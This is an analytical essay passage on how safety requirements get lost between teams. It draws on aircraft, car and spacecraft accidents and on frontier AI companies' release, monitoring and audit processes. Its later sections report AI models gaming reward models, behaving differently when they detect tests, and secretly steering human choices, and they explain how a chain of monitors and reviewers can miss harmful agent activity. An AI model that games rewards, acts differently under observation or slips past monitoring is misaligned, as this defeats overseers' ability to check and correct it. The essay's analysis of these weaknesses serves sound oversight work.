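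The main works that Feakins and colleagues criticise predate their paper, but contain answers to some of its criticisms. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, and noted that developers could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe the practice as being at an early stage and admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. They still recommend that developers start writing and sharing cases now, so that companies and governments can learn how to produce and review them.

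There is also a technical reason to rely on tests of the finished model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. An aircraft engineer can often predict the effect of a stronger part, but an AI developer is less able to predict how a change in the training data will affect behaviour. Records of careful development therefore can't replace tests at release, but they can still show which dangers the developer was trying to prevent and whether anyone dropped one along the way.

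Even with a complete development record, a company would still have to decide what the requirements should be. Feakins and colleagues call this one of the biggest challenges, because other industries can derive many safety requirements from established standards, while frontier AI has few such standards. A company can preserve a requirement from its first draft to its release decision, but the requirement may still be too weak.

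A safety case may also need revising after release. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on a model that another company can update without notice. If this happened to the hospital's assistant, the old recall figure would describe a model the hospital no longer used. The vendor could revise the case only if it knew about the update, so its contract with the model's supplier would have to require notice.

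### Does arguing for safety cloud judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases should be the main thing AI companies publish about their risks. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing one puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". The company will want to look good, and he thinks it would very likely proceed even if it could not make a convincing case. Researchers would then face pressure to produce a weak case, and might become less willing to look for evidence of danger.

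He instead proposes a risk report that would collect the important evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Outside experts with no financial conflict would review the full version and comment on anything the company removed before publication. In the hospital example, such a report could state that nobody had tested messages in other languages, without having to fit this into an argument for release.

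Greenblatt also considers an objection about the burden of proof. If a company has to prove safety and fails, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, whereas a company that only has to report evidence may find nothing alarming because it did not look very hard, and go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects that they would respond by writing bad safety cases and that criticism would not be enough to stop them. He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

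Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies to AI safety cases as people write them now, and that a proper one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case counts against this reply, because it came from an established defence industry with its own regulations, and its writers still set out to confirm what they already believed.

Other researchers have found that writing a safety case improves their thinking. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes one who worked out a possible defence against AI systems that share a flaw, and who credited the attempt to write a comprehensive case. This is a single anecdote, but it resembles that of the analyst in Cheng and colleagues' study, who noticed untested assumptions while writing arguments down.

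Renaming the document may not do much by itself. A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that calling it a risk report would make its authors more candid, and Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases" had a similar aim. The incentives would change more if the company gave an outsider access to the evidence and could not release the model until it had answered that person's objections. Barrett and colleagues began their review by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which gave them a reason to look for gaps in DeepMind's safety case. However, they could not delay a release, and DeepMind had already published the case.

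## Accident investigations from other industries

After a serious accident, official investigators can collect documents from several organisations and question people on both sides of a handoff. Few other researchers get that much access. Like the Nimrod Review, their reports can show where a particular requirement changed or got lost. The four accidents below involved a spacecraft, a car part, an airliner and a self-driving test car. Only the last involved AI, so the others apply to AI companies only by analogy.

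### Mars Climate Orbiter: a requirement nobody tested

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it was going into orbit around Mars. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and ran its daily operations, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory navigated it. The spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to take excess spin out of the flywheels that controlled which way it pointed. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. A ground program called Small Forces calculated the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

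An interface specification for the Mars Climate Orbiter required a data file to give the push from each thruster firing in newton-seconds, a metric unit. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the program producing the file used pound-seconds instead. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10. The navigators followed the specification and read this as 10 newton-seconds, so they underestimated every firing by a factor of 4.45.

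The written requirement was correct and clear, but according to NASA (2009), neither the people who wrote the program nor those who tested it used the specification properly. The investigation board found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end. A test using one thruster firing with a known answer would have exposed the mistake. The orbiter's computer also did the calculation, in the right units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch.

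The navigators were also working from an outdated domain assumption. Sunlight pressing on the orbiter's lopsided solar panel made the flywheels build up spin, and engineers had planned to cancel this out by turning the spacecraft over every day. They later decided the daily turn was unnecessary and dropped it, but nobody told the navigators. Without it, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the units error affected each firing. The change was clearly lost in the handoff to the navigators, who had joined the project shortly before launch and had not attended its design reviews.

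There were warnings. Formatting faults made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, the team could see that its figures were too small. They discussed the problem by email and did not put it through the project's formal process for reporting anomalies. Meanwhile, the expected distance between the orbiter and Mars kept shrinking:

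| When | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, in mid-September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculation after the loss, in the right units | 57 km |

The orbiter needed an altitude of at least 80 km to survive. Even the last estimate was above that, though the estimated altitude had halved in little more than a week. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path but did not carry it out, partly because nobody had finished the analysis and procedures for it.

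Once NASA's engineers found the units error, they could correct the data by multiplying by 4.45. An AI company would find it harder to correct a recall figure passed along without a description of its test set, because there is no fixed factor for converting recall on English messages into recall on Spanish ones.

### The GM ignition switch: a specification overruled and a reason lost

In March 2001 a General Motors engineer sent a supplier the specification for the ignition switch of a new small car. Turning the key from "Run" to "Accessory" had to take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque, or twisting force, so that the key would not slip while someone was driving. A statement of facts that GM accepted in its agreement with the Department of Justice (2015) describes what followed.

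The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly came back "Not OK". One reading was as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The supplier warned that a stiffer switch could strain other parts, cost more and cause delay. The GM engineer, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", told the supplier to carry on. The switch went into the Saturn Ion and later the Chevrolet Cobalt. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) gives a torque of 9.24 for a 2005 switch, about 60% of the minimum.

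The engineer knew the specified number and knew that the switch did not meet it, but he overruled the specification. It is less clear that anyone had told him what the number was for. If the key slipped out of "Run", the engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM asked a lawyer, Valukas, to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), he told US senators that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand the effect on the airbags.

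Drivers, journalists and GM's own staff soon reported that Cobalts were stalling. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* recounts that GM's engineers accepted that the switch was the cause but saw stalls as a matter of "customer convenience". Because of that label, GM treated a safety requirement as a product improvement that had to pay for itself. In March 2005 GM closed its first inquiry without action, saying that no fix offered "an acceptable business case". It also rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the stalls.

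One manager objected because he thought a driver who suddenly lost power steering and brakes was in danger. He thought GM should fix the switch whatever it cost, but even he was not thinking about the airbags. A written link from the torque figure to the airbags might have strengthened his case, though colleagues who did not consider a stall in traffic dangerous might still have resisted.

In February 2005, GM sent dealers a weaker form of the warning but did not send it to customers. In the notice, described in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), GM named the low torque as the cause of the problem and said that customers should take unessential items off their key chains. Drivers were left to compensate for a switch that did not meet its requirement, and they relied on dealers to tell them how.

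In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number, so the records listed the weak and strong switches as the same part. Investigators later noticed that airbag failures in crashes were far more common in cars from before the 2008 model year. They could not explain this, because their records showed no change to the switch and the engineer told them he had made none. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and saw the difference. GM took another ten months to recall the car.

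An older record was also misleading. A chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) includes an October 2004 complaint about keys that turned too easily. GM had closed the complaint with a code meaning "part met requirements". The part had never met them, but anyone who checked the complaint file and not the supplier's test results would have concluded that it did.

The same thing could happen with software. If an AI company updates a model without changing its name, a customer who sees a change in the error rate can't trace it to the update. Giving each version its own label takes almost no effort and would have saved GM's investigators years.

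People still disagree about how innocent the misunderstanding was. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas found no deliberate cover-up and blamed individual errors and a committee system in which nobody could identify who had made a decision. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, replied that he had left out documents showing that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. In the 2015 agreement, GM accepted that from the spring of 2012 some of its staff knew the switch was dangerous and kept the matter outside the normal recall process while they prepared to explain it. A lost requirement cannot explain what those staff did. The agreement therefore counts against the view that there was no concealment at all, but it does not settle what the engineers believed in 2005.

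### Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rating without its assumptions

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and under some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing at first meant MCAS only for higher speeds, but in March 2016 it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that the maximum distance MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

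Test-flight staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, knew about this change. Key certification engineers there told the inspector general that they did not, and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need did not know either. They were relying on a description of a weaker system.

Telling them might not have been enough, because Boeing left its own safety assessment unchanged after it revised MCAS in 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed parts of that assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. The rating determined how strict the requirements were for the equipment, the crew's procedures and their training. After the revision, Boeing had pilots try the stronger MCAS in a simulator and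 concluded that the rating need not change.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice if the stabiliser moved by itself and would counter it at once, without needing exceptional skill. FAA guidance allowed this assumption, and Boeing made it for all its aircraft.

But the simulator test left out most of what would make the assumption doubtful. Boeing's staff moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating any fault that could cause MCAS to do so. In the aircraft as first delivered, MCAS could be activated by a bad reading from just one of the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The faulty sensor would also make the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore gave pilots only one problem to recognise, instead of the several they would face at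 once in the air.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than its twin. The stabiliser pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it nearly every time, then lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. The crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault can set off when they estimate how pilots will react.

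The rating "major" was recorded without its assumptions, so someone who read it in a safety document could not tell that it came from tests with a single, clean failure. Separately, information about the change in MCAS's power was lost between Boeing and parts of the FAA. An FAA engineer who had heard of the change might have asked for a more realistic test, or might have accepted Boeing's assumption, since it came from the FAA's own guidance.

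Frontier AI companies face a related problem whenever they give a model new tools or let it act without prior approval. A test of how much harm the model could do with its old permissions is weak evidence of how much it could do with the new ones. Rerunning the same test helps only if its assumptions about the people supervising the model still hold.

### Uber's test car: an assumption without an owner

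On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The requirement to account for them was missing from the start rather than lost in a handoff.

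Other protections could have made up for this, but Uber had weakened them. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its computer was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had also programmed its own software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before acting, because false alarms might make the car brake hard. In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the staff in each car from two people to one.

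Each decision had a reason, and each depended on the operator to watch the road and brake in time, but the operator was looking at a phone that night.

In van Lamsweerde's terms, the operator's attention was an expectation, which somebody has to make true. Uber told operators to watch the road and banned them from using phones. It had cameras inside the cars, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The self-driving unit had no safety manager and no separate safety division, and nobody was clearly responsible for finding out whether an operator working alone could keep paying attention to a car that nearly always drove itself.

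The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Replacing that operator would have left Uber relying on the next one to watch for rare events, which people are known to do badly. Listing the operator's failure first can obscure this problem by making the crash look like one person's lapse.

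This case applies most directly of the four to current AI products. A company that relies on users to approve an AI agent's commands, or on a nurse to read its alerts, has also moved part of a safety requirement from software to a person. The company can test whether people notice a bad command among hundreds of harmless ones.

### Counting causes

Four accidents are too few to show which failures are typical. Two older studies counted the causes of larger sets of failures, though both are small by modern standards.

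For *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), computer scientist Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, as complete systems. Very few were ordinary coding mistakes inside one part of the program. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came mostly from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Those misunderstandings arose mainly between teams. Among the dangerous errors that made the software do the wrong thing, roughly three-fifths on Voyager and four-fifths on Galileo occurred because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement.

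This supports the view that handoffs are a weak point, but the stage of testing makes them look weaker than they are. Programmers normally find coding mistakes earlier, when they test each part alone, so most of those mistakes are gone by the time engineers assemble the whole system. That leaves the problems that appear only when the parts are combined. Counting every error from the first day of programming would give coding mistakes a larger share.

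The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, first published its guide *Out of Control* in 1995. The guide analyses 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, such as those that run chemical plants and machinery, and assigns each to the stage where its main cause arose.

| Stage of the main cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 21% |
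| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44% is 15 of 34 incidents. The 34 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. Changes made in service come second, which is consistent with the MCAS case.

"Specification" is also a broad category. It includes both hazards that nobody had thought of and conditions that someone knew about but failed to pass on, and only the second kind is a handoff loss. Assigning one main cause to each incident hides further differences. Mars Climate Orbiter would probably count under design and implementation, because its specification was right. Uber's crash could count under specification, because the software did not allow for the pedestrian, or under operation, because the operator was inattentive. These figures show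 that many failures begin before anyone writes code, but not how many begin at a handoff.

### What accidents leave out

Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so even if they find a lost requirement in most of the accidents they study, it doesn't follow that losing one is very dangerous or very common.

Two hypothetical industries each release 10,000 products and each have ten accidents, eight of which involve a lost safety requirement.

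| | First industry | Second industry |
|---|---|---|
| Products that lost a requirement | 2,000 | 200 |
| Accidents among those products | 8 | 8 |
| Accidents among all other products | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a product with a lost requirement has an accident | 0.4% | 4% |

If one industry lost safety requirements ten times as often as another, but each loss was a tenth as likely to cause an accident, investigators' files would look the same in both. Detecting the difference would require examining products that never had an accident, which investigators have no reason to do.

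The same records can also look different once people know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who have been told how an event ended judge that ending more predictable than people who have not. After the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost, the navigators' emails about odd figures looked like an ignored warning. At the time, they concerned a file that had been faulty for months, on a mission that many people considered routine. It is fairer to ask what someone could have noticed without knowing the outcome. They could have noticed the switch that scored "Not OK" and the Nimrod's long list of open hazards. They could also have noticed that the end-to-end test was missing, because there was a specification to test against.

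An investigator's task affects the findings too. The Mars Climate Orbiter board had only a few weeks, because a second spacecraft was due to land on Mars that December. It concentrated on causes that might affect the landing, particularly staffing, training and communication, which managers could still change. Valukas reported to the board of the company he was investigating, and his law firm went on to represent GM in its 2015 agreement with prosecutors. That does not make his account wrong, and GM gave him access to more than 41 million documents. But at a 2014 hearing, members of Congress complained that he had not fully explained why the switch was approved or why GM had not treated stalling as a safety issue (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

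Death counts for GM's faulty ignition switches vary by source. In the 2015 agreement, GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the front airbags from inflating. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths linked to the faulty ignitions.

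## How AI companies say a safety requirement reaches a release

Companies that build frontier AI publish descriptions of their safety process, partly to comply with laws in California and the European Union. In these descriptions, a safety requirement can reach a release in two ways. Safety staff may decide which abilities would make a model dangerous, so that executives can check for them before a release. Staff may also write down how a model should behave and then train it to behave that way.

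### From a threshold to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. For biological weapons, the route looks like this:

| Step | What it contains | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety intent | Models should not help cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI sets the policy |
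| "High" threshold | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, approves the analysis behind it |
| Capabilities Report | Evidence on whether the model has crossed the threshold | The Safety Advisory Group reviews it |
| Safeguards Report | Evidence that the protections work | The Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation |
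| Release | Approval or rejection of the recommendation | OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees |

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's advisory group may recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, but executives can reject this advice.

OpenAI can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but it must add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. People have to judge which safeguards are sufficient and whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, describes the routine tests as proxies and leaves the conclusion to "a holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Such judgement can catch a danger that the tests miss, but it is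 harder for others to check than a pass mark.

Some risks never reach this gate. OpenAI tracks an ability under the Preparedness Framework only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that it can be measured. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other controls, including its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. Harmful manipulation has since become one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign is easier to recognise in real use than in a test, but it also means OpenAI has published no threshold for manipulation that could delay a launch.

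The two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. An accident that killed 200 people would meet the threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but would fall well short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, because one document follows the law and the other sets out the company's own approach. Still, two colleagues could agree that a model poses no catastrophic risk and mean different things by it. Carlile calls this a semantic boundary.

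When OpenAI accepts a remaining risk under the Frontier Governance Framework, it must document why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons "may no longer hold". It could record domain assumptions there, such as the language of the hospital assistant's test messages.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. The people weakening a requirement this way would know what they were giving up and would have to say so publicly, so the change would not be a handoff loss.

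Other companies' release processes have similar parts. OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the important decisions to go ahead or stop are still made by people, either senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or members of safety and security committees. At Google DeepMind, it is harder to connect the evidence with a decision. Outside reviewers who had read its Frontier Safety Framework could not tell whether the safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro had influenced that model's release.

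### Before the public release

A safety review at launch comes too late for some dangers, because a company's own staff and agents use a model long before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

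| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and internal systems | The model's training, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' data and tools, in far more varied settings | The model's training, automatic filters and investigations of misuse |

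Before employees use a model for real work, staff test whether it tries to get round security restrictions. They also replay records of past coding sessions to see how the model behaves. For a public release, staff run more tests and write a system card, and outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also revisit the warnings that monitors raised during internal use, so that this evidence can inform the release decision.

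One of OpenAI's protections avoids a handoff. Its Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the Control Room acts on the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the company had asked every researcher to build one in, some would probably have forgotten. But somebody still has to notice the problem and give the instruction.

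OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what should happen when a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. People on call in the safety, security and research teams all receive an alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, even if nobody has proved that the activity is dangerous.

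A model used inside a company may still lack protections that the public version has. Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI told reporters that companies often run models internally without their usual safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan also suspects that the tests companies publish do not represent where people have actually used the models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models with safeguards switched off in tests that led to break-ins at other companies. There can be a good reason to switch them off, since refusals would get in the way of testing what a model can do. But readers can't assume that a filter on the public product is also there when the company uses the same model internally.

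### When the model or the standard changes

OpenAI promises to reassess its safeguards if new evidence emerges, and it publishes separate documents for some changes. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of its posts on the subject, includes an October 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card that covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra's separate name avoids the confusion that GM caused by reusing a part number. A customer who reads an addendum still has to work out which of the original card's claims apply to the new model.

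A model sometimes changes before the safety standard for it exists. The 2025 Preparedness Framework has a level above "High", called "Critical", for dangers without precedent, but OpenAI had not yet written its safeguards standard. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified good enough safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach this level for cyberattacks. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and was still defining and introducing stronger security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The threshold worked as a warning, but OpenAI was deciding what the warning required at a bad time, when it already had the model and was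 under pressure to resume work.

OpenAI now wants the argument for safety to start earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. This is closer to what Feakins and colleagues recommend. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on a framework for these practices. It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

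### From a written policy to a model's behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution describe how a model should behave. The final recipient of these requirements is the model, so a clear, current document can reach the right people without changing what the model does.

Staff have to turn the written text into training to get the behaviour it describes. They may write examples of good answers, or build a reward model, which is a program that scores the model's answers during training. The score then acts as an acceptance criterion, and the model may learn to satisfy it in a way nobody intended. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, and says it is improving its reward models and training its models to be more honest about their limitations.

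Suppose the maker of the hospital assistant writes that the model should tell nurses when it is unsure whether a message is urgent. An engineer builds a reward model that gives a point for every expression of doubt. The assistant learns to add "this may be urgent" to every message, including requests for repeat prescriptions. It gets a perfect score, but nurses can't tell from the warning when it is unsure. The written policy was fine, but the requirement was lost when the engineer turned it into a score.

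Anthropic's constitution sets out reasons as well as rules, and the company's researchers have compared ways of teaching models to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, describes how they trained older Claude models and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on that test to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score too, but did not improve the results of separate audits.

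Someone who received only a good score therefore could not tell whether the model had learned the intended behaviour or just how to handle that kind of test. The experiments suggest that teaching the reasons can help, though success on fictional dilemmas does not guarantee the same behaviour in a real company's systems. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

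Asking the model what it has understood would not show whether it will follow a rule. A doctor who repeats back a patient's details has probably taken them in, but a model may recite a rule correctly and then break it, much as Yang and colleagues' coding agents violated bans they had been shown.

Companies therefore have to watch what the model does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, all of which have limits. Models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. If a company uses such a test to decide whether to release a model, one that had not taken in the policy could pass.

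OpenAI puts isolation first during research because it does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. But isolation becomes less useful once employees and customers need the model to reach their files and tools. If the model did not learn a policy in training, fewer other protections then remain.

### Safety work passed to AI agents

At frontier companies, an AI agent may now write the code, prepare the tests and summarise the results, but most research on handoffs assumes that people are on both sides. Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluator Apollo Research collected the companies' disclosures about this work by agents. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its systems. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

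These figures measure the amount of work, not who controls it. A more useful measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise and correct it and approve the result. A researcher who makes such a request may leave out a safety condition that a colleague would have known about, much as the product manager did in the hospital example.

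Agents also do most of the checking. Automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. After automatic filtering and an AI-written summary, people review about 50 of the flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that this is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

The small share is not a failure in itself, because nobody needs to read a million harmless transcripts. It would be more useful to know how many harmful ones get through. Between the agent's action and the human reviewer is a chain of restatements, like the conversations about triclosan. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of harmful transcripts, filtering and summarising preserve the evidence in 80% of those, and the reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive:

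0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.65

About a third would escape notice, although each step looks fairly reliable. The real rates could be much better or worse. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airport security in the United States similarly projects images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Such a test may overstate how well reviewers normally perform if they suspect it is happening, but it would check the whole chain rather than only the monitor at the start.

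They also recommend that companies list the decisions they will never leave to an agent. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but has not said which ones. Formal approval may not be enough. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agent influenced them, because they might sometimes have chosen the same option without it. An executive who reads only an agent's summary of a Capabilities Report could be influenced in a similar way.

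Apollo has a stake in this argument because it evaluates AI companies and recommends more outside evaluation. However, the figures come from the companies, which choose what to count and when to publish.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to see mainly the model, so they could not easily find out whether staff read the monitors' alerts or what happened to a warning. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent assessors employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents.

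In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six people from METR. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed range of work. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

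Access is most useful when assessors know what they are trying to disprove. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims about monitoring for assessors to test. One is that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent that had started running without permission. A claim about "every setting" is easier to refute than an assurance that monitoring is thorough, because a single unmonitored setting disproves it.

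Redactions can make a published assessment harder to check. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but say that most of the decisive evidence is missing from the public version. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was also dropped midway through the assessment. Redactions may protect trade secrets or prevent misuse, but METR's readers receive the conclusion without the evidence, as NASA's senior managers did with "Acceptable Risk", and have to trust that the assessors saw enough to support it.

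GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate a serious problem. Escalation matters because the right to publish a warning does not include the power to stop a release. If a company can also ask for publication to be delayed, the warning may appear after customers have started using the model.

### Whether anyone follows the process

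A document can show what a company has promised, but not whether staff did it. It can be hard for outsiders to tell even who does the work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, a change that would not show in the text of the company's framework. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

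Records of particular events are better evidence. In September 2026 an OpenAI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule applies only to the most serious alerts, so this was not necessarily a breach, but someone who knew only the rule might have expected a much quicker stop. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to publishing reports of such behaviour. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, but if people disagree, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders.

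The published chain from advisory group to executives and board also gives no stated role to many of the people who shape a product, including product managers. If the advisory group recommends a release only for certain uses, someone has to put that limit into the product brief, the sales material and the instructions to customers. A product manager might get the full recommendation, a list of banned features or just the news that the model has passed, and each would lead to a different product under the same approval.

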